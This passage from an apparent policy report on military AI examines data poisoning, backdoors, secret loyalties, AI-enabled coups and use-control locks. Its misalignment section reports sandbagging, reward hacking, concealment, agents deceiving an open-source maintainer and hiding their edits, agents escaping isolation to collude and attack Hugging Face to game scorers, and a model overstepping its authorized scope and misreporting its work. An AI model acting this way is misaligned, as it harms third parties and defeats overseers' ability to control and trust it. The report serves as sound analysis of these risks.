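The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The number needed hardly changed with model size, even though larger models train on more text. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. Some earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for that model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

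Screening the data offers limited protection. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter that catches 90% of them must plant 2,500, which is still tiny beside a training set equivalent to about 150 million such documents. Thiergart and colleagues require screening and human review of all outside data, but they concede that current methods can't reliably detect poison from a sophisticated attacker.

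Making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than sabotaging a weapon. Souly and colleagues did not test more complicated behavior, such as an agent taking a harmful action in particular circumstances, or check whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. A drone's recognition model is also a different kind of system from a language model. Still, the result from Souly and colleagues suggests that the size of a training set alone offers little protection.

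A backdoor also defeats the testing that works for accidents, because a saboteur can choose a trigger that testers are very unlikely to try. If the trigger is a certain pattern painted on a roof, the munitions could pass every test and then fail on the first day of a war.

The two-person rule has a similar weakness. It works on a warhead because a trained colleague can see a technician reach for the wrong cable. Two engineers who approve a training set together cannot spot the 250 bad documents in it, so neither would notice if the other had planted them. The rule is much more useful for actions a second person can understand, such as exporting the weights or installing an update.

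Outside suppliers make tampering harder to detect. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* reports that the American military increasingly depends on private software not originally designed for war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that the Pentagon's contracts are poorly suited to software that keeps changing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check proprietary systems. Without that data, the Pentagon may have to take the supplier's word that an update does only what it is supposed to do.

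### The identity of the thief

Whether a rival should help with any of this depends on who the intruder is.

Both states would normally want to stop a militia from stealing the planning agent, because a militia may be hard to deter and could use the agent on either side of the border. The owner needs roughly SL3 to prevent the theft, which is demanding but much easier than stopping a major state. Even so, the offering state has less at stake than it would with a stolen warhead, which could destroy one of its cities. A militia without drones would have little use for the agent.

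The militia may also not need to steal much. Transformer warns that Chinese companies' habit of publishing model weights could spread dangerous capabilities to groups outside any government's control. A militia that can download a good general model needs to steal only the specifically military parts, such as the model that recognizes missile launchers. Some states also arm militias that fight their rivals, and these states may be happy to see the militias acquire better software.

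The offering state will want the rival's security to hold against a hostile third state, but it could benefit from a theft by one of its own allies, because allies share intelligence.

Tampering by a third party is much more worrying. A third state or a terrorist group might try to start a war between the two states by altering the rival's target list so that its munitions hit the offering state's border guards. Cold War strategists called this a catalytic war. The offering state would be the victim and might retaliate against the wrong enemy, so it has a strong reason to help its rival keep saboteurs out.

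The last potential thief is the offering state itself, since intelligence services routinely spy on rivals' weapons. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. American agencies, in turn, accuse Chinese firms of copying American models. The United States and China would each be helping to secure systems that its own spies want to get into, so each would at most want the other's systems to be safe from everyone else.

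As a compromise, the offering state could help its rival reach SL3 and no further, which would stop militias, but some of the same measures would also hinder the offering state's own spies. The two-person rule, for example, restricts a technician paid by the CIA as much as one paid by a militia. The rival would also understand why the help stopped at SL3. It could accept the help and build the higher levels on its own, leaving the offering state's spies worse off than if the state had done nothing.

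The receiving state has to worry that the offering state can bypass the safeguards it supplies. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, and they rigged many of the machines so they could read the messages. The Soviet Union and China, which distrusted the company, were never customers. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar concern about backdoors in jointly developed AI infrastructure.

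A state may distrust even a domestic supplier. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American company, a "supply chain risk" after it refused to relax limits on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Record notes that the label usually applies to foreign vendors. A federal judge temporarily blocked a related ban on the company's tools. The dispute was about terms of use, not tampering. Still, if the Pentagon can treat an American supplier this way, it would surely not install a safeguard from Beijing.

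The two states' interests differ even more clearly over sabotage than over theft. In wartime, the offering state would want a backdoor that made the rival's munitions ignore the offering state's own missile launchers, but not one that made them attack at random. In terms of the always/never rule, it wants "always" to fail and "never" to hold. But the same care with data, updates and suppliers protects the weapon against both backdoors, so helping the rival prevent the second also helps it prevent the first.

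### Why nuclear rivals had less of this problem

During the Cold War, the superpowers planned to destroy each other's warheads but rarely tried to take them. A country with thousands of warheads had little use for one more, and a raid on a guarded base would have been an act of war. The nearest exception came in 1974, when the CIA raised part of an unguarded Soviet submarine that had sunk in the Pacific with nuclear missiles on board.

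After the Cold War, the United States could help Russia protect its weapons with fences and containers without giving up its own ability to attack them, because a fence that keeps out terrorists does not stop a missile. With military AI, however, an intruder who gets into the network that holds a planning agent may be able to copy it, corrupt it or switch it off. A state that helps its rival secure that network against thieves therefore gives up some of its own ability to disable the agent in a war.

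Model weights resemble bomb designs, which the superpowers did steal. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed to Moscow. Neither side would have helped the other protect its designs from espionage, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everybody else. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, both promised not to transfer the weapons to any other state or help states without them build their own. Neither had to give the other access to its weapons stores. A similar promise not to pass military models to militias or third states would avoid most of the conflict over security measures, although it would not prevent theft.

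### Help that doesn't require access

The owner of a secret weapon will try to protect it from spies without encouragement. As with accidents, foreign help adds most when the owner does not know about a danger, such as when someone has poisoned a public data set that both countries use. The state offering help would be harmed most if tampering could turn the weapon on that state's own people, and much less if a thief copied a model that is already easy to replace.

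Security measures are less awkward to share with a rival than better recognition software, because they don't improve a munition's aim. Strict security may even slow the rival down, since a network with no outside connections is inconvenient to work on and every update needs two approvals. But the state that shares them loses chances to spy on and sabotage the rival's systems, and a rival that trusts its security may deploy the weapon more widely.

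Standards are the easiest thing to share. RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft are already public, so Chinese and Russian engineers can apply them without telling anyone what they are protecting. They can also check most of the measures themselves, for example by testing a limit on how fast data leaves a building. Hardware and ready-made encryption deserve more suspicion, because weaknesses in them can be very hard to find.

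States can also share general advice on vetting. The United States already publishes the main steps of its nuclear screening program. It could add advice on how often to reassess people, how to run an interview or how to organize a two-person rule for software, without needing a list of the rival's engineers. The details are more sensitive, because a manual that explains exactly which warning signs American interviewers look for would help a foreign spy prepare for the interview.

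Incident warnings may be the most valuable, because they concern actual attacks. A warning about a poisoned public data set can identify the bad files, so everyone who uses the data can check for them without revealing which weapons depend on it. A warning about a flaw in widely used software works in much the same way, but the state that gives it may lose a way to break into other countries' systems. Intelligence agencies collect flaws that software makers don't yet know about and use them for such break-ins, and once an agency reports a flaw, the makers will probably fix it.

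Specific warnings are the hardest to give. Suppose American intelligence learns that a militia has bribed a technician at a Chinese drone depot. Telling Beijing might prevent a theft that would hurt both countries, but it would also reveal that the United States has an informant in the militia or access to the depot's communications. Beijing might then find the source and cut it off. The United States would probably take that risk if the militia planned to send the drones across a border and start a war, but would probably keep quiet if the militia only wanted to copy the software.

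## Making sure only authorized commanders can use the weapon

A brigade commander who wants to start a war on his own already has a working login, guards who recognize him, and a staff that expects his orders. He doesn't have to bribe a technician or break into a depot. Use control should stop him even if screening missed him years ago, but it should still let a commander with real orders use the weapon.

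### Codes, locks and switches

Nuclear use control starts outside the warhead. The crew of an American land-based missile can't launch it without a code from outside the control center. The crew receives the code in an emergency message once the President has authorized an attack, so it can't launch on its own decision. The Department of Defense applies the same principle to missile submarines and strategic bombers.

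These codes control the missile or the aircraft, so they wouldn't hinder somebody who had removed the warhead. The permissive action link (PAL) locks the weapon itself. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among those a PAL should stop, but identifies allies as the original motivation. Around 1960, a congressional inspection team in Europe found a plane on alert with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and American nuclear weapons ready on board, and the only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

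The earliest locks were mechanical combination locks. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, describes the electronic types that followed:

| PAL type | Code | Limit on wrong guesses | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 digits | None listed | 10,000 |
| B | 4 digits | In later versions | 10,000 |
| C | 6 digits | Yes | 1 million |
| D | 6 digits, several codes | Yes | 1 million |
| F | 12 digits, several codes | Yes | 1 trillion |

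A thief who tried one code every ten seconds could try every four-digit code in 28 hours, but would need about 300,000 years to try every 12-digit code. Limiting guesses also protects a short code. If the lock shuts after ten wrong attempts, the thief has one chance in 1,000 of guessing a four-digit code. Giving a weapon several codes lets commanders unlock one group of weapons with a single message and leave the rest locked.

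The thief might wire around the lock instead of guessing the code. This was fairly easy with the first PALs, which designers attached to the weapon's circuits. They buried later versions deep inside the weapon, and in the most advanced types, tampering or entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon until it goes back to the factory.

Other devices cover cases where a lock may not be enough. Command disablement lets a person on the spot break essential parts of the warhead without an explosion, for instance when a base is about to fall. Active protection responds to tampering automatically. The sensor that detects the accelerations of flight also makes it harder for a thief who has a warhead but no missile to set it off. Few of these devices are universal, and the United States installs them as early as possible in assembly and removes them as late as possible in dismantlement.

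These locks depend on people who want them to work. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the codes in its missile silos to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies it. Bellovin objects in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Blair confused PALs with a separate kind of use control system. The correction is fair, but if the story is true, the code still protected nothing.

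### Who holds the ability to fire

Blair's story is at least believable, because soldiers tend to worry that a weapon won't work when they need it, while their political leaders also worry that soldiers will use it without permission. The political scientist Peter Feaver built much of his work on this conflict. His *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, distinguishes two ways of handling it. Under assertive control, civilians keep the ability to use the weapons for themselves, while under delegative control they give the military that ability and rely on its judgment.

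Assertive control protects the "never" in the always/never rule, but an enemy who kills the leaders or cuts them off may leave the whole arsenal locked. Under delegative control, the weapons remain usable after such an attack, though a general could start a war. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, examine a compromise called pre-delegation, in which leaders let lower-level commanders use special weapons under conditions set in advance. President Eisenhower did this in the 1950s because a nuclear attack might come too fast for anyone to consult him. A leader who pre-delegates authorizes an action without knowing when or how somebody will take it.

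A state may keep tight control of its nuclear weapons in peacetime and loosen it as a crisis gets worse. In *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), Narang argues that every state hands over the ability to use its weapons at some point, whoever formally has the authority. An article in War on the Rocks adds that American safeguards focus on the period before the President first authorizes nuclear use. But the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, when restraint matters most.

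"Always" and "never" do conflict, but a well-chosen procedure can sometimes improve both. Suppose that each officer who can approve a release is reachable in 90% of emergencies and has a 1% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others:

| Approvals required | Authorized release can go ahead | Disloyal officers could release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 0.01% |
| 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 3% |
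| 2 of 3 | 97% | 0.03% |

Requiring approval from any two of three officers, rather than from a single officer, makes the weapon both less likely to be used without authorization and less likely to be unusable when commanders need it. This assumes the officers fail independently, but one bomb or one jammer may cut off all three.

### A signed order for 20 munitions

Designers of military AI can borrow most of these devices, and modern cryptography improves some of them. In the running example, headquarters could attach a digital signature to each release order. Headquarters would compute the signature from the text of the order and a secret number, the private key. Each munition holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. If anyone changes even one digit of the coordinates, the check fails. An enemy who takes a captured munition apart finds only the public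 key and so can't forge an order.

The order would identify the 20 munitions, the corners of the square, and the start and end of the two hours. It would also need a serial number, or someone could record the order and replay it later.

Time and area limits can help contain accidents, but for use control they must bind the commander as well as the machine. A brigade commander who can edit the map can move the permitted area across the border. Headquarters would therefore have to sign the outer limits, and the munition would have to reject any order that exceeds them, even from a commander with a valid login. The clock needs similar protection, because anyone who can set it back can revive an expired order.

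Remote recall is like command disablement done from a distance. Nobody can recall an American nuclear ballistic missile in flight, but a loitering munition that circles for two hours gives commanders time to change their minds.

A signature still doesn't settle the most important choice, which is what to hit. A ballistic missile has its target before it leaves the silo, but the planning agent chooses targets after release. If there are 60 vehicles in the square, there are about four quadrillion ways to pick 20 of them, and one signature authorizes every possible selection. If the agent picked an ambulance, headquarters could prove afterwards who released the munitions, when and where, but no person would have decided to hit it.

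This is pre-delegation to a machine, and it is worse in one respect than pre-delegation to a general, because Eisenhower could question a general about what he would do and court-martial him if he did something else. Headquarters might instead sign a list of individual targets, which works for bridges but not for launchers that nobody has found yet. Or a person could approve each attack. For 20 munitions, that means one decision every six minutes on average, probably with several arriving at once, and each decision would need a working radio link.

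### When the enemy jams the link

An enemy will try to cut that link. In Ukraine, both sides have jammed drones so heavily that both have turned to fiber-optic cables and to software that steers the drone through the last part of an attack without an operator.

The owner has to decide in advance what the munitions will do if they receive no signal. With simple recall, they continue unless they receive a signal to stop, so jamming doesn't affect the attack but prevents recall. With continued authorization, they stop unless they keep receiving a signal to continue. This is safer, because a mutinous brigade commander's munitions stop as soon as headquarters stops sending the signal.

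Jamming can disable many of the munitions if they need regular renewals. Suppose they need one every ten minutes, or 11 in two hours, and each renewal has a 90% chance of getting through moderate jamming. The chance that a munition receives all 11 is 0.9^11, or 31%, so only about six of the 20 would still be working at the end. If a munition stands down only after three misses in a row, its chance of lasting the two hours rises to 99%, and nearly all 20 would still be working. But headquarters would then need 30 minutes instead of ten to stop a mutiny by withholding renewals, and a munition flying at 100 km/h covers 50 km in that time.

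Even the generous version assumes that renewals fail at random, but a jammer that covers the whole square for half an hour switches off all 20 munitions. Continued authorization therefore gives the enemy a way to disable the weapons, which few generals will accept on the first day of a war. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes the same problem with nuclear forces, where heavily safeguarded weapons are more likely to be destroyed or deactivated in a crisis.

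Schneider used a wargame with 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect nuclear stability. Fear that an enemy could attack their command systems encouraged players to delegate authority or automate, but did not push them to strike first. Overconfidence in their own ability to hack the other side was more dangerous, because it made them more willing to attack its nuclear forces. Wargames are limited evidence, and these players were thinking about nuclear weapons, but an owner of jammed munitions could plausibly react the same way and remove the need for renewals.

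The offering state is also the state most likely to do the jamming. It would like its rival to keep tight control over 20 munitions, but in a war its own electronic warfare units would give the rival a strong reason to give up that control.

### Forces that need fewer people

Rulers have their own reasons to care about use control, because an officer who can use a weapon without orders may use it against them. In April 1961, France exploded a nuclear device at its test site in Algeria while French generals there were in revolt against President de Gaulle. By some accounts, the aim was to keep the device out of the rebels' hands. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

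Forethought argues that AI could make coups much easier, even in established democracies. Anyone who seizes power today depends on people who can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of elite units balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. Machines could do the work of many such people. If an illegal attack needs 200 people, each with a 2% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. If machines reduce the number of people needed to five, that chance falls to about 10%.

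The machines must then obey somebody, and Forethought sees several ways for that to go wrong. A head of state could insist that military robots follow him because he is commander in chief. The designers might train the robots to obey both him and the law without settling which comes first, and in a crisis the military could deploy them before anyone has settled it. Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, says in a podcast interview, Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), that he thinks current American law might allow designers to make robots that simply follow the President's instructions.

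Filan objected that a third of an army should lose to the other two thirds. Davidson answered with the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats coups as a problem of coordination. Soldiers don't want to shoot one another, so most join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army is with them, and if nobody contradicts them, the army soon joins them. Davidson concluded that a coup might succeed with only 10% of military robots secretly loyal to the plotters, provided the other 90% do nothing.

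That last condition creates a problem for anyone who designs locks. A weapon that stands down when its orders conflict is very reassuring to the country next door, but it also helps the plotters, who need the 90% to stand down.

A secret loyalty is harder to deal with than a stolen code. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines it as a model advancing a particular actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. If the signature check runs on separate hardware, a planning agent loyal to a faction can't release the munitions without an order. But once someone gives a valid order, the agent can spare the faction's units and find reasons to attack the faction's opponents, and the signature check would not detect it.

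How close AI models are to having secret loyalties depends on what counts as a loyalty. Kwon and colleagues say that researchers can already train simple versions into openly available models, and that auditors who can only question the model miss them. *AI Integrity*, from the policy institute IAPS, also says that backdoors with a fixed trigger are feasible. But it judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence to secretly serve someone in situations that person hadn't foreseen.

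Forethought concedes that its argument depends on AI far more capable than what existed in 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. The 20 munitions in the running example could kill a president in his motorcade but couldn't occupy a ministry. *AI is a bureaucratic technology*, an essay on AI and the state, also points out that modern war relies on logistics and many individual decisions. People who fuel, load and repair the drones can still go on strike. Davidson answers that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually replace them too, which may be true but means the danger is further in the future.

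A coup plotter might also find military AI unreliable. Just Security's *Is AI the right sword for democracy* argues that forces dependent on AI may be less governable than well-trained people, because complex systems behave unpredictably and enemies can hack them. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Forethought's report, argues that a usurper would have to trust AI to seize power for him and would have few people left to control it, so an AI with its own aims could keep the power for itself.

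It is also not obvious that soldiers' freedom to refuse orders is always good. In Lawfare, two writers fiercely criticized a third for arguing that political neutrality sometimes requires soldiers to disobey civilian leaders. People carried out all of those 200 coups, and many of the colonels involved could not have used munitions that check signatures. Strict use control would most likely make coups from the middle of an army harder and coups from the top easier.

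Forethought proposes dividing control so that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials, and governments would buy from several suppliers. This is quite different from the American nuclear model, in which the locks protect the President's sole authority.

Secret loyalties may also be easier to find than other hidden flaws. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 forum essay, estimates that only about 25 people are high-priority suspects, so testers can probe for loyalty to each of them by name. One plotter is unlikely to have corrupted every company's models, so defenders can use models from different companies to check one another's work. The plotter must tell somebody or something what to do, which leaves records. Catching the plotter also prevents another attempt. Defenders can practice planting loyalties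 themselves to learn what traces they leave.

These are good reasons as long as someone independent wants to check the AI for secret loyalties. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* observes that American agencies have a strong incentive to search for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but officials have no incentive to search for loyalty to themselves. It proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress. Russia and China have nothing similar. Their leaders would presumably welcome a search for loyalty to their generals but forbid a search for loyalty to themselves.

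### What a supplied lock would do for each side

A ruler who fears a coup has his own reason to want locks on his weapons, and China and Pakistan have both shown interest in permissive action links (PALs). He also needs less foreign technology than he would have in the 1960s, when making a tamper-resistant lock required a weapons laboratory. His own engineers can now use published standards for digital signatures. Resistance from his officers may be a bigger obstacle. The American military opposed PALs for years and accepted them partly because locked weapons could safely be deployed in more places.

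A rival would reasonably fear that supplied hardware gave the supplier control over its weapons, because the permissive action link (PAL) began as a way to control weapons in someone else's hands. A second public key hidden inside a chip would be enough to let the supplier sign its own recall orders. The supplier could also include a random number generator whose output it can predict, which would help it work out the private key. In 2014 the American standards agency NIST withdrew a generator from its recommendations after press reports that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness of this kind. The ability to recall a rival's munitions on the first day of a war would be much more valuable to an American officer than protection against mutiny.

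Letting the offering state help with installation makes this worse. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the access an evaluator needs to verify a model would also let someone shape it. It was writing about American agencies and companies, and the point is stronger when the evaluator works for an enemy. Foreign engineers would also learn how many approvals a release needs and who can give them. If two officers must both approve, killing one of them disables the weapons, while a rule requiring any two of three officers raises that number to two.

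The offering state also gains protection against wars that the rival's government didn't choose. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that when lower-level commanders can use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, escalation becomes more likely even if neither side crosses the other's red lines. Loitering munitions are far less destructive, but a brigade commander who sends 20 of them into the offering state's border posts could still start a war. If the rival's government disowned the attack, signed orders might help support its account, but a log without a signature from headquarters wouldn't prove that headquarters gave no order, because it could have sent the order outside the logged system.

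Locks don't prevent attacks that the ruler wants. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons has the same limit, since a human can decide to attack. The Nautilus paper argues that a weapon that might go off even when nobody has crossed a red line gives the other side little reason to comply with a threat. Firm use control would therefore make a rival's threats more persuasive, although it would also give the state offering the controls more confidence that restraint will keep it safe.

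The rival may also use better locks to spread its weapons more widely, as the Americans did. Suppose it arms ten brigades, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of an unauthorized release, for a total risk of about 1% a year. A lock that reduces each brigade's risk to one in 10,000 cuts the total to about 0.1%. If the rival then trusts the lock enough to arm 100 brigades, the total returns to about 1%, and the offering state faces ten times as many munitions under a ruler who can rely on them.

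As with security, procedures and published designs, such as two-of-three approval, are the safest help to offer and to accept. The offering state could also promise not to jam or hack the rival's recall links in peacetime. The rival would then have less reason to build munitions that work without those links, but the offering state would be giving up practice at something it intends to do in a war.

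## Misalignment as a fourth way to lose control

Suppose headquarters signs an order for 20 munitions, specifying the correct square and two hours. The munitions check the signature, the sensors work, and nobody has tampered with the software. The planning agent then attacks things that no one at headquarters wanted to hit. The owner doesn't control its weapon, even though safety, security and use control have all succeeded.

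An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its operators intend. If it then acts outside their direction, AI researchers usually call this loss of control, although in nuclear documents that phrase means lost custody of a weapon. A planning agent can be misaligned and a warhead can't, because only the agent chooses targets. Its developers shape those choices through training instead of specifying each one, so they may not know exactly what the agent has learned to pursue.

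### Three forms of misalignment

The simplest form of misalignment starts with a badly specified objective. Developers often train an agent by scoring its results, and the agent learns whatever raises the score. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

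The planning agent could go wrong in the same way if its score is the number of launchers that the damage assessment software lists as destroyed. Suppose 14 of 20 munitions aimed at working launchers would succeed. The software always counts a burned-out launcher as destroyed, so an agent that sends all 20 munitions at old wrecks scores 20 instead of 14 and leaves the working launchers intact. Rewarding the agent for finding hidden launchers could be much more dangerous, because it may learn that attacking a barracks brings them out.

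An AI can learn the wrong goal even when it is trained with a good scoring rule, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the far right of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the right end. It still jumped over obstacles as well as before, but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

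Suppose the planning agent trained in exercises that always had more than 20 launchers. The goals "destroy launchers" and "use every munition" would produce the same behavior in those exercises. In a war with only six launchers in the square, an agent that learned the second goal sends six of its 20 munitions at them and the other 14 at the next most suitable vehicles. It may correctly label those vehicles as buses and attack them anyway, so better recognition software wouldn't help.

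The third form is concealment. If commanders cancel attacks whenever a report mentions civilian vehicles, and training rewards completed attacks, the agent may learn to leave those vehicles out of its reports. A more capable agent might behave well whenever its inputs resemble an exercise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a hypothetical nuclear command system that shows its operators perfect authentication logs and appears to advise restraint, while its underlying reasoning ignores an ally's information and favors a preemptive strike. Nobody has reported such a system, but researchers have observed concealment in experiments.

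Some of the most careful evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. The researchers built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that gave a model the chance to secretly break a rule or do badly on purpose. In one, the model came across a document indicating that its developer wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50% on a chemistry test, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers.

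Across the evaluations, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to consider explicit rules against such behavior before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%. For a smaller model, o4-mini, it fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behavior, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory. At 0.4%, an agent that performed 500 tasks in a campaign would act covertly about twice. The evaluations were designed to tempt the models, so ordinary tasks should produce fewer cases, unless the agent behaved well only because it recognized the tests.

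### The comparison with accidents

Misalignment resembles an accident in that nobody at headquarters wants any of this to happen, and treating it as one is reasonable when an engineer has made an honest mistake in writing the score. But many protections against accidents work best when faults are scattered and nothing is searching for a way around them.

Suppose that each of the 20 munitions has an independent one in 100 chance of attacking the wrong thing. Something goes wrong in 18% of releases, but usually with only one munition. Suppose instead that the agent directing all 20 has a one in 100 chance of meeting conditions that trigger a bad goal. Something goes wrong in only 1% of releases, but then all 20 munitions attack the wrong things. The average number of bad attacks is the same, 0.2 per release. But 20 bad attacks at once look like an offensive to the country across the border,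 while a single one looks like a fault.

Ordinary software faults can also affect every copy of a system, but a misaligned agent may try another route when something blocks it. Lightning is very unlikely to reproduce the pattern that opens a stronglink, but an agent that needs the pattern to complete its task might find it in a file.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found agents trying other routes during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models had to solve a challenge on simulated networks. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet:

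| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

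AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. That was an ordinary accident, but in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the task.

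The difference between models also suggests that the setup wasn't the only cause, although the numbers are small and some of the other models may have lacked the skill to do the same things. The runs weren't fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI is still unsure how far the agents treated the people they deceived as characters in a fictional test.

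### Copies as insiders

A misaligned agent with a login, a task and access to weapons is in some ways more like a disloyal employee than a broken part. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares models that conceal their behavior to malware that stays inactive until it reaches a real target. On that view, misalignment would be a branch of security. This is useful for engineers because it encourages them to give the agent as little access as possible and to check its work even when it has behaved well so far.

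The comparison does not hold for measures that depend on people differing from one another. A second approval adds little if it comes from a copy of the planning agent with the same information, because the copy will probably approve whatever the original proposed.

A much larger incident that July showed how copies can act together. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how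 to control them.

Each agent's instructions told it to break into a target program using one particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to trick the software that would score them, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that software worked. They expected it to read the record of their actions and catch them cheating, but OpenAI was not using that kind of scorer.

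A human conspiracy on this scale would probably have collapsed, because some members would have refused to join and others would have talked. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it. Several gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, and one received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none did. If each agent had had the same 2% chance of raising the alarm as each soldier in the coup example, about 26 would have done so.

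That comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because they had no obvious way to report anything. But one declined to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretenses, after which the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which may partly explain why they took instructions from one another so readily. When impersonation became a problem, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures, the same technique headquarters would use to control the munitions.

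The investigation has limits. OpenAI did not pay for it, but it chose the period and could remove confidential information from the published account. The three investigators also had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. About 5% of the attackers were copies of that model, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but couldn't be sure they would have noticed. They did notice that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it, which made it a weaker check, just as the two-person rule offers little protection when both people think alike.

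### Valid orders

Misalignment might instead be a form of unauthorized use. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. One of the problems was what the company calls scope authorization. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done.

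These findings come from OpenAI's own tests, and the press accounts give no rates. Even with more evidence, models are hard to compare. OpenAI claims that the earlier GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. Both may be right, because an agent can improve in most situations and get worse in a few. A general therefore can't get a single reliable figure for how often an agent will exceed its orders.

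Use control helps when the owner can write the limit down. Separate software can block an outside tool that headquarters has not approved, just as a munition can reject coordinates outside the square. Use control helps less when headquarters has left the choice of targets to the agent. Unlike a brigade commander who fires without orders, the agent that attacks 14 buses has a valid order, the right munitions and permission to choose its targets.

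If "unauthorized" described any attack the commander wouldn't have wanted, it would also cover the attack by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. No lock could enforce that definition, because a lock checks the order, not what the commander wanted.

Misalignment overlaps with all three older categories, and some cases of a badly written score could reasonably still be classed as accidents. A separate category is useful in practice because a state could reduce its accident rate, vet its staff and sign every order without learning whether its agent pursues the right goal.

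### Nuclear measures that still work

Several nuclear measures remain useful, provided they don't rely on the agent's cooperation:

| Nuclear measure | Value against a misaligned agent |
|---|---|
| Weaklinks, such as a fuze with its own clock | High, if the agent can't alter them |
| Stronglinks | Lower, because the agent may find the pattern |
| Screening | Lower, because the agent may behave better during a test |
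| Two-person rule | Low with a copy, higher with a person or a different model |
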